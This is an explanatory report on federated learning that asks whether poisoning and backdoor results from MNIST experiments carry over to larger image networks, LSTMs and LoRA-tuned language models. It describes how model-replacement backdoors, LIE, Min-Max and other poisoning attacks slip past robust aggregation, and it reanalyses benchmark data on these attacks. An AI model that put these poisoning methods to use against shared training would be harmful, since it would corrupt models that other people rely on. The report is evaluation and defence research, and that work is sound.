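# Do federated-learning attack and defence results on MNIST carry over to larger models and language data?

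## Federated learning, its attackers and the standard MNIST experiment

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate participants. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates and sends back an improved model. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) gives three commercial examples: Google uses federated learning to predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and WeBank to predict credit risk.

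Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check that an update came from honest training. A client under an attacker's control can send any numbers. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against such clients, along with attacks that get past them. Most of the defence papers include tests on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using networks that are tiny by current standards. Someone who wants to protect a deeper network, a text model or a large language model has to decide how much of that evidence still applies.

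### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and every round has the same steps:

1. The server picks some of its clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters).
2. Each chosen client computes an update from its own data.
3. The clients send their updates to the server.
4. The server applies an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the many updates into one.
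5. The server changes the model by that combined update, scaled by a learning rate, and the next round begins.

The two standard algorithms differ at step 2. In FedSGD, a client computes one gradient (the direction in which the model's error changes fastest) on a batch of its data and sends it. In FedAvg, the client takes many gradient steps on its own, often several full passes over its data, and sends the difference between the model it ended with and the one it received.

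FedAvg needs far fewer rounds than FedSGD. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan and colleagues introduced FedAvg and compared the two methods on a small MNIST network. With the digits shuffled evenly among clients, FedAvg with ten local passes in batches of ten reached 97% accuracy in 34 rounds, about 43 times fewer than FedSGD. When each client held only two of the ten digits, FedAvg took 497 rounds, only 3.7 times fewer than FedSGD.

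Even with no attacker present, one MNIST result in that paper did not carry over to language data. On shuffled MNIST, training took 34 rounds with ten local passes and 92 with one, at the same batch size. For a large next-word model, one local pass worked better than five.

The number of rounds also affects security. A malicious client can interfere each time the server selects it, so it gets many more chances in a run of about 1,470 FedSGD rounds than in a run of 34.

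### What the attackers want

Attackers use untargeted poisoning to lower the shared model's accuracy on all inputs. In the crude versions, a malicious client flips the labels in its training data, reverses the sign of its update, or sends random noise.

Stronger versions start from an estimate of what the honest clients are sending. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes several. "A Little Is Enough" (LIE) computes the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for every parameter, then sends a value a small number of standard deviations from the mean. Min-Max pushes its update as far as it can while staying no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Another attack, known as Fang, Trim or Stat-Opt, pushes each parameter against the direction in which the honest average would move it. LIE and Min-Max scale with the spread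 of the honest updates, so an attacker using them can send more extreme values when those updates differ more.

A backdoor is a narrower attack, in which the attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph, and leaves the model's other behaviour intact. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. *RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) gives the arithmetic of one common method, model replacement. If the server averages *n* updates with a learning rate of 1, a single attacker multiplies its own update by *n*. Late in training the honest updates are close to zero, so the average almost equals the attacker's unscaled update, and the shared model becomes almost identical to the attacker's.

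Gradient inversion aims to recover a client's private data. The attacker, often the server itself or someone who intercepts its traffic, searches for an input that would have produced the gradient the client sent. The attack succeeds if it recovers a recognisable image or sentence, regardless of the shared model's accuracy.

### How the server combines updates

The simplest aggregation rule is the mean, which a single extreme update can drag anywhere. Four alternatives recur throughout the literature:

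- **Median.** For each parameter separately, take the middle value among the clients.
- **Trimmed mean.** For each parameter separately, discard the *m* largest and *m* smallest values and average the rest, where *m* is the number of malicious clients the server allows for.
- **Krum.** Treat each update as one point in space. For each, add up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours (*n* − *m* − 2 of them), and keep only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates.
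- **Norm clipping.** If an update is longer than a fixed limit *M*, shrink it to length *M*, then take the mean.

A made-up example with five clients and a single parameter shows how these defences behave. Four clients are honest and the fifth sends −10. In the first case the honest values are close together (0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2), and in the second they are scattered (−1.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.2). The honest average is 1.05 in both cases, so a perfect defence would return 1.05.

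| Rule | Honest values close together | Honest values scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Trimmed mean (*m* = 1) | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Krum (*m* = 1) | 1.00 or 1.10 (a tie) | 0.50 |
| Clipping at 1.5, then mean | 0.54 | 0.20 |

The mean moves in the wrong direction. In the first case, trimmed mean throws out −10 and 1.2 and averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so the attack shifts the result by only 0.05. In the second, it throws out −10 and 3.2, and the result falls by about 0.72. The damage is about fourteen times larger, although the formula and the attacker's value are the same and only the honest clients' updates differ. Anything that spreads honest updates apart, such as a harder task or clients with more varied data, can weaken a defence in this way.

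### The standard small experiment

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. A typical experimenter divides the training images among 100 simulated clients, 600 apiece, and trains a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. A common choice, in *Decentralized Federated Averaging* (2021), among others, has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 200 units and ten outputs. Its parameters are quick to count:

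- first layer: 784 × 200 weights + 200 biases = 157,000
- second layer: 200 × 200 weights + 200 biases = 40,200
- output layer: 200 × 10 weights + 10 biases = 2,010

The network in the standard experiment has 199,210 parameters, so an update is a list of 199,210 numbers. The details vary from paper to paper. Mouri and colleagues, for example, use hidden layers of 600 and 100 units, for a total of 532,110 parameters, but they also have 100 clients with 600 images each.

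Experiments conventionally treat 20% of the clients as malicious. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) calls that share unreasonable for practical systems but uses it so that its results can be compared with earlier work.

The experimenter must also decide how to divide the images among clients. Shuffling them at random gives every client the same mix of digits, so the data are identically distributed. To create heterogeneity, some researchers give each client only two digits. Others draw each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions, and set its parameter to control how uneven the mixes are. A third scheme, usually called FCJ, sorts clients into groups that each favour one class. Khan and colleagues point out that clients within a group still have identically distributed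 data, which makes the scheme less heterogeneous than it looks.

Several other image datasets are similar to MNIST. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing instead of digits. FEMNIST has 671,585 images of letters and digits in 62 classes, grouped by 3,400 writers, so each writer can serve as a client and researchers don't have to split the data artificially. CIFAR-10, with 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, is the usual next step up in difficulty.

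### What changes with a larger model

Three larger set-ups stand for the systems to which a reader might want to apply an MNIST result.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *EnCAgg*. ResNet-18 is an image network with 17 convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns, and one fully connected layer. Shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers.

An LSTM processes text one word at a time and stores a running summary of the earlier words. Khan and colleagues train one on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The clients are 342,477 users of the site, and the server selects 50 of them per round.

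The third is a language model with seven billion parameters that the clients fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In a typical model of this size, one weight matrix is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 adds a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold 65,536 numbers. Adding such a pair to two weight matrices in each of 32 layers gives about 4.2 million trainable numbers, roughly 0.06% of the model.

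| Model | Task | Possible outputs | Parameters | Numbers in one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-200-200-10 network | MNIST digits | 10 | 199,210 | 199,210 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | about 11 million | about 11 million |
| LSTM | next word | about 10,000 | about 4 million | about 4 million |
| Language model with LoRA | text generation | tens of thousands | about 7 billion | about 4.2 million |

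The order of these setups by size depends on whether we measure the model or its update. The language model is some 35,000 times larger than the MNIST network, but its LoRA update is only about 21 times longer, and shorter than ResNet-18's. The text models also choose among thousands of outputs, compared with ten for the image models. The language model starts from pretrained weights, while the MNIST network starts from random ones. The Stack Overflow clients are real people with their own writing habits. An experimenter who moves from the first row to the last changes all of this at once and cannot attribute a different result to any one cause.

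### How common the MNIST habit is

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and recorded how each one tested its proposal. Their table lists MNIST in 35 papers (70%) and as the only dataset in six (12%), which does not quite match their headline figure that around 30% "solely use" MNIST. In 2023 they had written, more carefully, that about 30% base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, a group that includes papers that also used other datasets.

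The survey has more to say about the rest of the set-up:

- About half of the papers use identically distributed data.
- About 40% test only against simple attacks such as random noise, label flipping or sign flipping.
- About 40% train with FedSGD, the slower algorithm.
- Only 20% use FEMNIST.
- Only 24% simulate the cross-device setting, in which thousands or millions of phones take part and the server hears from a few of them at a time.

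These habits tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. Identically distributed data keep the honest updates close together, as in the first column of the five-client table, so a noisy or sign-flipped update is easy to spot. FedSGD, however, helps the attacker by giving it more rounds. A paper that combines all these habits tests its defence under conditions that differ from a real deployment in several ways, not all of which favour the defence.

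Few papers in the survey use language data, though more do than its text suggests. Khan and colleagues write of an "exclusive reliance on image-classification datasets", yet their table shows a text dataset in eight or nine of the 50 papers (one entry is doubtful). Most of these involve classifying tweets by sentiment, news stories by topic, or Yelp and Amazon reviews by rating. Only two papers use datasets that usually serve for predicting the next word or character, namely Reddit comments and Shakespeare's plays. The newest of the 50 papers dates from 2023, so the survey doesn't cover more recent work.

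More recent work suggests that reliance on MNIST has loosened a little. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, reports that MNIST and CIFAR-10 "remain foundational". It sorts defences into six families and lists the datasets for each. All six lists include MNIST, and none includes a text dataset. The survey adds that most studies try only one heterogeneous split of the data, usually a simple one in which clients have different mixes of labels.

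Two papers from 2026 use a range of datasets. Mouri and colleagues test their attack on four image datasets, one of shopping records and one of readings from phone motion sensors. All but the sensor dataset are identically distributed by default, and none contains language. Zhang and colleagues test their defence on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news-recommendation dataset with 65,238 articles and 50,000 users, where the model has to process text. Two papers are far too few to estimate how often each kind of data is used, but they fit the survey's description of a field that has added datasets to MNIST without moving away from images.

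### Does the choice of dataset matter?

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues defend testing only on images, saying that this loses no generality because "attacks and defenses are independent of the classification task". They don't argue for this claim, but a simple argument is that every aggregation rule described above takes lists of numbers and returns a list of numbers. The formula for the median, for example, is the same whether the model is trained on images or text.

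Their own results fit the claim reasonably well, since the attacks and defences performed similarly on handwritten digits grouped by writer, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they planted backdoors in the models, the attack success rate with plain averaging was 99% or 100% on all three image sets. The median reduced it to between 1.6% and 2.0%, and norm clipping to between 5.5% and 8.0%. When malicious clients sent random weights instead, trimmed mean left the model at about 10% accuracy on every dataset, the same as guessing.

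All three sets consist of small images in ten classes, and the attacks were simple. Text was left out on the assumption that image results carry over to it, so the experiment cannot show whether they do.

Khan and colleagues take the opposite view and call MNIST "intrinsically robust". They argue that the task is so easy that attacks do little harm even without a defence, so an experimenter cannot tell whether high accuracy is due to the defence or to the easy task. They base this on re-tests of existing defences. Trimmed mean, for example, lost about two points of accuracy on MNIST and about 32 on CIFAR-10.

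Figures from Zhang and colleagues, which include runs with no defence, also support them. With up to 10% of clients malicious and the LIE attack, plain averaging lost about two points on MNIST (from 99.4% to 97.4%), so a useless defence would have looked excellent there. It lost 45 points on CIFAR-10 (from 82.0% to 37.1%), and its score on the news data fell from 65.2 to 51.5, where 50 is equivalent to guessing.

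This is good evidence that the MNIST test was too easy, but weaker evidence that the digits were the reason. The CIFAR-10 run also used a different network and learning rate, and it lasted 5,000 rounds rather than 500, which gave the attackers ten times as many opportunities. MNIST is also not robust under all conditions. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the Stat-Opt attack reduced MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. When they repeated the attack with a well-tuned FedAvg that needed only 50 rounds, accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. "Intrinsically robust" is therefore too strong, because the robustness depends on the attack and the training method as well as the digits.

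The five-client example shows how both sides can be partly right. The rule is independent of the task, but the protection it gives depends on the spread of the honest updates, which varies with the task.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. When someone says that an MNIST result transfers to a larger model, they may mean any of these:

- **The size of the effect carries over.** An attack that costs ten points of accuracy on MNIST costs about ten on the larger model.
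- **The ranking carries over.** The attack that did most harm on MNIST still does most harm, or the best defence is still the best, whatever the actual numbers.
- **The verdict carries over.** A defence that worked on MNIST still works, and one that failed still fails, by some threshold that the experimenter has fixed beforehand.

The ranking of attacks, the size of their effects and the verdict on what works do not always carry over together. Suppose attack A lowers accuracy by two points on MNIST and attack B by one, and that on CIFAR-10 they lower it by 40 and 20. The ranking is the same, but the effects are 20 times larger. If "works" means losing fewer than five points, the verdict changes too. If A instead lowers accuracy by one point on CIFAR-10 and B by two, the ranking reverses, but the verdict stays the same and the sizes barely change.

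The evidence from Khan and colleagues concerns size and verdict, and leaves open whether MNIST results rank methods correctly. Taken literally, the independence claim would require all three kinds of transfer, although the results behind it mostly concern the verdict. Which kind matters depends on the decision. A researcher choosing which of two defences to develop further needs only a reliable ranking, while a hospital about to deploy one needs the verdict to hold on its own model and data.

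## Checking that the MNIST experiment could have shown a defence failing

Before asking whether an MNIST result transfers, a reader should check that the experiment could have shown the defence failing. If the attack did little harm even without a defence (the ceiling problem), the experiment can't show that the defence works.

### The share of damage removed

Three accuracies are enough to detect the problem. Let *C* be the accuracy with no attack (clean), *A* the accuracy under attack without the defence, and *D* the accuracy under the same attack with the defence. Then:

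share of damage removed = (*D* − *A*) / (*C* − *A*)

A share of 1 means the defence undid all of the attack's damage, and 0 means it undid none. A negative share means the model performed worse with the defence than without it.

The denominator, *C* − *A*, is the damage the attack did. When it is close to zero, the share becomes meaningless, as a made-up example shows:

| Task | *C* | *A* | *D* | Share |
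|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 82.0 | 42.0 | 72.0 | 0.75 |
| Hard task, *D* 0.3 points lower | 82.0 | 42.0 | 71.7 | 0.74 |
| Easy task | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 0.75 |
| Easy task, *D* 0.3 points lower | 98.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 0.00 |
| Easy task, *D* 0.3 points higher | 98.0 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 1.50 |

An error of 0.3 points is realistic, since an accuracy of 98% on MNIST's test set has a margin of about 0.3 points either way from the choice of images alone. Retraining from a different random start adds more variation. An error of *e* points in *D* shifts the share by *e* / (*C* − *A*). If results vary by half a point between runs and the experimenter wants the share to within 0.1, the attack has to lower accuracy by at least five points.

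### Trimmed mean on four datasets

Khan and colleagues re-tested trimmed mean on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients carrying out the Stat-Opt attack. They report that accuracy under FedAvg fell by less than 1% on MNIST and by up to 50% on the other datasets, with the largest drop on CIFAR-10.

Both numbers are somewhat uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper the loss on MNIST is two points, and the 2023 paper by Khan and colleagues has the same mismatch. The 32-point loss on CIFAR-10 mentioned earlier was a fall from 82% to 50%, so the later "50%" may be that end point, mistakenly given as the loss. In a separate CIFAR-10 run in the 2025 paper, which used an older image network called AlexNet, the loss was 28 points, from 70.8% to 42.7%. The loss on FEMNIST was 16 or 17 points, from 82%. Whichever of these figures is used, the loss on CIFAR-10 is more than ten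 times the loss on MNIST.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage. In the AlexNet run, accuracy on one of the ten classes fell from 75.8% to 17.3%, about twice the overall fall. Khan and colleagues then removed 90% of the images from the other nine classes. With this unbalanced data, overall accuracy fell from 68% to 48%, but the average of the ten per-class accuracies fell by nearly half, from 52% to 27%. The one large class was less affected, which kept overall accuracy higher.

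These re-tests give *C* and *D* for trimmed mean but no *A*, because they don't include plain averaging under the same attack on these four datasets. A two-point loss on MNIST could therefore mean that trimmed mean blocked a dangerous attack or that the attack was harmless. Plain averaging lost about as little in the EnCAgg runs described earlier, which suggests the attack was harmless, but those runs used a different attack and fewer malicious clients.

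Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, supply the missing column in a benchmark called FLPoison. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and ran the same attacks against plain averaging and 17 defences. The table averages over their model-poisoning attacks, in which malicious clients tamper directly with their updates. FedOpt is a family of algorithms, including FedAvg, in which clients take several local steps. The heterogeneous data come from a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.5.

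| Training | Client data | No attack | Plain mean, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked | Share of damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | identical | 96.9 | 71.2 | 72.6 | 0.05 |
| FedSGD | heterogeneous | 93.7 | 47.0 | 39.8 | −0.15 |
| FedOpt | identical | 98.5 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 0.00 |
| FedOpt | heterogeneous | 91.4 | 56.5 | 48.8 | −0.22 |

The shares are approximate because the no-attack figures are averages over all the defences, but the attacks did between 23 and 47 points of damage on MNIST, and trimmed mean removed almost none of it. With heterogeneous clients, trimmed mean did worse than no defence. An experimenter could see from this table, without a CIFAR-10 run, that trimmed mean did not work, so the digits alone do not create the ceiling.

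### The training algorithm can change the verdict

The Stat-Opt attack lowered MNIST accuracy by 15 points under FedSGD but only two under FedAvg, with the same digits and the same share of malicious clients. If a defence "works" when accuracy falls by fewer than five points, trimmed mean fails under FedSGD and works under FedAvg.

Much of the difference comes from the number of malicious updates. The FedSGD figures are from *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), in which 20 malicious clients took part in every round and sent 40,000 updates in total. In the much shorter FedAvg run, 20 malicious clients would have sent 1,000.

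The comparison somewhat favours FedAvg, because Khan and colleagues tuned it for high accuracy but set up FedSGD to match the accuracy in earlier papers. Tuning both would have been more careful. Still, in their own runs the attacked model was at least as accurate with FedAvg as with FedSGD on all four datasets.

FLPoison found a smaller effect in the same direction. Trimmed mean ended 2.5 points higher with several local steps than with FedSGD on identical data, and 9 points higher on heterogeneous data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that model-poisoning attacks are stronger under FedSGD, and this holds for each attack averaged over their datasets and splits. However, switching to a faster algorithm does not guarantee protection against a particular attack. On MNIST with identical client data, LIE was stronger with several local steps, where accuracy averaged over the defences was 53.1%,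 compared with 88.7% under FedSGD.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "FedAvg". Cao and colleagues use it to mean that the server takes a weighted mean, but their clients compute one mini-batch per round by default, so the training is FedSGD in the sense used here.

### FedRecover: repairing a poisoned model

FedRecover is used after the server has trained a poisoned model and a detector such as FLDetector has identified the malicious clients. The safe remedy is to remove those clients and retrain from the beginning, but the honest clients then have to do as much work as they did the first time. Cao and colleagues wanted the server to do most of that work itself, using its stored records of every global model and every client's update.

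The recovery run starts from a fresh model and goes through the rounds again. In each round the server needs to know what update an honest client would send for the *new* model, while its records hold only the update for the *old* one. It estimates the difference:

*g*′ = *g* + *H*(*w*′ − *w*)

Here *w* is the stored model, *g* is the client's stored update, *w*′ is the model in the recovery run, and *g*′ is the update the server needs. *H* is the Hessian averaged along the line from *w* to *w*′. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes with the parameters.

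For example, suppose the model has one parameter, *w*, and a client's error is (*w* − 3)². Its gradient is 2(*w* − 3) and *H* is 2 everywhere. The server stored *w* = 1 and *g* = −4, and the recovery model is now at 2. The estimate is −4 + 2 × (2 − 1) = −2, which is exactly the gradient the client would have sent. If the server had wrongly put *H* at 3, it would have got −1, which is off by 1. This gap grows with distance from the stored model, so at five units away the same wrong *H* would put the estimate off by 5.

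For a neural network, *H* varies with the model's parameters and is too big to write down. For the 199,210-parameter MNIST network, it would have nearly 40 billion entries. The server instead uses L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the product *H*(*w*′ − *w*) from a few recent rounds for which the server has both the old and the new update exactly. FedRecover therefore has to collect real updates from the clients now and then. By default, it does this in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimated value looks abnormally large. Excluding the abnormal cases, that is about 222 of 2,000 rounds, or 11%.

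Cao and colleagues prove a bound on how far FedRecover's model can be from one retrained without the attackers. If each client's error surface is bowl-shaped with curvature of at least *μ*, and no estimate is off by more than *M*, the final distance is at most *ηM* / (1 − √(1 − *ημ*)), where *η* is the learning rate. For a small learning rate this is about 2*M*/*μ*, so the bound is looser when the estimates are worse or the curvature is lower. The proof also assumes that the server uses the mean and that the detector caught every attacker. They acknowledge that neural networks may not meet these conditions, so the evidence for FedRecover comes from experiments. They used four datasets but reported most results on MNIST only.

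Khan and colleagues repeated the test with more datasets. The first training run used trimmed mean under the Stat-Opt attack, so the "attacked" column gives the accuracy of a model that already had a weak defence. No attacker took part in the recovery.

| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | Recovered | Points below clean | Share of damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92 | 80 | 91 | 1 | 0.92 |
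| Fashion-MNIST | 75.2 | 64 | 72.7 | 2.5 | 0.78 |
| FEMNIST | 82 | 66 | 71 to 74 | 8 to 11 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66 | – | about 47 | 19 | – |

The FEMNIST row has a range because the main comparison gives a gap of 11 points, while a later passage gives 74% accuracy after recovery. The clean CIFAR-10 figure comes from the 2023 paper, which also reports an attacked MNIST accuracy of 76% in an appendix. Using that MNIST figure would raise the MNIST share only from 0.92 to 0.94. The four-point discrepancy matters little because the attack lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points, so this MNIST test, unlike the FedAvg one, could have shown the defence failing. FedRecover passed it but did much worse on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10.

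A further control avoids the ceiling problem. In 2023, Khan and colleagues ran FedRecover on models that nobody had attacked. It should have returned the original accuracy, but it reached 79% instead of 82% on FEMNIST and 61% instead of 66% on CIFAR-10. FedRecover's estimates alone caused these losses. After an attack, the stored models come from poisoned training and are probably further from the models in the recovery run. The one-parameter example shows why that would make the estimates worse.

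With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues report "perfect recovery" on MNIST. The attack had lowered accuracy by only two points, so this is the ceiling problem again, and half a point of random variation would shift the share of lost accuracy recovered by 0.25. They also found that, in that setting, retraining from scratch with the same number of real updates matched FedRecover's accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. On FEMNIST, 40 rounds of retraining reached about 80%, while FedRecover with the same amount of communication reached about 76%.

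This comparison with plain retraining matters more than the share of damage removed, because a server could retrain for as many rounds as FedRecover needs real updates. Cao and colleagues had seen part of this problem, finding that retraining needed fewer rounds than FedRecover when clients processed more than about 30 mini-batches per round, though at 50 mini-batches retraining took over 30 times as much computation. FedRecover's saving in communication therefore depends on clients doing little training per round.

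### Heterogeneity on Fashion-MNIST

The clearest evidence on what weakens trimmed mean comes from Khan and colleagues, who divided Fashion-MNIST among the clients in different ways while keeping the network and the attack the same. The clients differ more with a higher bias in an FCJ split or a lower parameter in a Dirichlet split.

| Split | No attack | Stat-Opt attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
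| FCJ, bias 0.1 | 89 | 84 | 5 |
| FCJ, bias 0.9 | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Dirichlet, 0.5 | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Dirichlet, 0.1 | 86 | 59 | 27 |

Moving from the milder to the harsher Dirichlet split lowered accuracy by two points without an attack, but it more than tripled the accuracy lost to the attack. Dyn-Opt, a stronger attack that adapts its direction and size to the honest updates in each round, reduced the accuracy in the last row to 51%.

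Khan and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the complexity of the task, which they judge by clean accuracy. The Dirichlet rows show that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, because the two models recognised clothes almost equally well but one was far easier to poison. Their explanation for the splits, that scattered honest updates leave more room for a malicious one to go unnoticed, fits the five-client example better. However, Dirichlet splits also give clients very different amounts of data, while FCJ clients have almost equal amounts, so the type of split changes two things at once.

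FedRecover's results on Fashion-MNIST look different depending on the measure. Khan and colleagues trained with FedSGD for 500 rounds and gave all three accuracies for five splits:

| Split | Clean | Attacked | Recovered | Points below clean | Share of damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCJ, 0.3 | 85.2 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 7.0 | −0.07 |
| FCJ, 0.7 | 85.2 | 61.1 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 0.48 |
| FCJ, 1.0 | 84.6 | 35.8 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 0.23 |
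| Dirichlet, 0.7 | 84.7 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 8.2 | −0.11 |
| Dirichlet, 0.3 | 85.0 | 73.7 | 71.7 | 13.3 | −0.18 |

They judge FedRecover by how close the recovered model comes to clean accuracy, and conclude that it generally works well when heterogeneity is low. The share of the damage it removed does not support that conclusion. In three of the five splits, including the two mildest, the recovered model was slightly less accurate than the poisoned one. It ended close to clean accuracy because the attack had done little damage. FedRecover removed a substantial part of the damage only where the damage was large, and even there at least half remained.

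The earlier Fashion-MNIST test ran for 2,000 rounds with a lower learning rate and gave a share of 0.78. Changing the schedule and the split turned this fairly good result into a failure, even though the dataset stayed the same.

### What else changed along with the dataset

Most of the comparisons between datasets change several things at once:

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed besides the dataset |
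|---|---|---|
| FedRecover, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | network, FedSGD, 2,000 rounds, 100 clients | learning rate (0.03 and 0.003) |
| FedRecover, MNIST and FEMNIST | network, share of malicious clients | FedSGD to FedAvg, 2,000 rounds to 200, 100 clients to 300, artificial split to real writers |
| FedRecover, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 100 clients, type of split | small network to the 20-layer ResNet-20, FedSGD to FedAvg, 2,000 rounds to 100, more frequent real updates |
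| Trimmed mean, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | FedAvg, attack, share of malicious clients | network and training schedule |

Only the first row comes close to isolating the effect of the dataset, and in that row the share fell modestly, from 0.92 to 0.78. The learning rate may explain part of that drop, since the Fashion-MNIST model reached only 75% accuracy without an attack, while other settings reached 85% or more.

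The large drops are in the rows where several possible causes changed at once. The change of algorithm probably did not cause them, because Khan and colleagues found that FedAvg made FedRecover's estimates more accurate on MNIST, and FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 did worse even though they also used FedAvg. The other possible causes are the images, the network, the number of rounds and, for FEMNIST, the differences between real writers. Training ResNet-20 on MNIST with the CIFAR-10 schedule would separate the effect of the photographs from the rest, but neither re-test paper includes such a run.

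## Comparing the ranking of attacks and defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The re-tests of trimmed mean and FedRecover each cover a single defence, so they can't show whether attacks and defences rank in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Testing that requires running many attacks and defences in the same way on both datasets.

### The FLPoison benchmark

In the FLPoison benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two training algorithms (FedSGD and FedOpt) and two ways of dividing the data (identical and heterogeneous), which makes 2,040 settings.

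The MNIST runs used LeNet-5 and the CIFAR-10 runs used ResNet-18, so the network changes along with the images. The FedSGD runs also differed in length, with 500 rounds on MNIST and 800 on CIFAR-10. Researchers still pair the datasets and networks in this way. *StratFL* (October 2026), for example, uses a two-layer convolutional network for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. In the comparisons below, "MNIST" and "CIFAR-10" therefore mean each dataset together with its usual network.

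Eight of the 15 are model-poisoning attacks. They include random (Gaussian) noise, sign flipping, Fang, Min-Max and "A Little Is Enough", which the benchmark abbreviates to ALIE rather than LIE. The other three are new here:

- **Inner product manipulation (IPM).** Malicious clients add up the honest updates and send a negative multiple of the total, to turn the combined update away from the direction that reduces the model's error.
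- **Min-Sum.** This resembles Min-Max, but the attacker limits the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates instead of the largest single distance.
- **Mimic.** Every malicious client copies the update of one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence.

### Rank correlation, worked through

Zhang and colleagues name the strongest attacks and defences on each dataset, but they don't measure how closely the two rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It is +1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations in this section were calculated for this report from the benchmark's published averages.

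For *n* methods, the calculation has three steps. Rank the methods on each dataset, take the difference *d* between each method's two ranks, and put the squared differences into the formula

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Of the eight model-poisoning attacks, the one that left the lowest accuracy ranks first. Each accuracy is an average over all the defences, both algorithms and both ways of dividing the data. Tied attacks each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill.

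| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MNIST rank | CIFAR-10 rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPM | 56.4 | 65.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 12.25 |
| Min-Sum | 57.3 | 65.7 | 2 | 6.5 | 20.25 |
| ALIE | 57.6 | 70.1 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| Sign flipping | 57.9 | 54.2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Min-Max | 60.3 | 65.7 | 5 | 6.5 | 2.25 |
| Fang | 60.9 | 50.5 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Random noise | 66.5 | 50.3 | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| Mimic | 93.7 | 65.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 12.25 |

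The last column adds up to 125, so ρ = 1 − 750/504 = −0.49, or −0.51 with an exact correction for ties. Random noise rose from seventh on MNIST to first on CIFAR-10, while ALIE fell from third to last.

The sizes of the effects didn't carry over either, and MNIST wasn't always the easier dataset to defend. Without an attack, average accuracy was 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10. Unexpectedly, the eight attacks lowered it more on MNIST, by an average of 31 points compared with 10 on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues found the opposite when they re-tested trimmed mean, which lost far more accuracy on CIFAR-10.

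### How much of the agreement could be luck

With only a few methods, two unrelated rankings can look similar or opposite by chance. The usual safeguard is a 5% threshold, a correlation that unrelated rankings would exceed, in either direction, only about one time in 20. The threshold is roughly 0.74 for eight methods and 0.49 for 17.

| Methods, and how to rank them | Number | Correlation | 5% threshold |
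|---|---|---|---|
| Model-poisoning attacks, by accuracy | 8 | −0.49 | 0.74 |
| Data-poisoning attacks, by attack success rate | 7 | +0.54 | 0.79 |
| Defences against model poisoning, by accuracy | 17 | +0.58 | 0.49 |
| Defences against data poisoning, by attack success rate | 16 | +0.79 | 0.50 |

Only the figures for defences are distinguishable from zero. Unrelated rankings would often give a figure as low as the −0.49 for model-poisoning attacks, so it is not evidence that the order reverses on CIFAR-10. That figure is also sensitive to small changes in the results, because the six strongest attacks on MNIST are within 4.5 points of each other. IPM ranks first and sign flipping fourth, but they are only 1.5 points apart. The benchmark's tables give no margins of error, and a small change between runs could move an attack several places.

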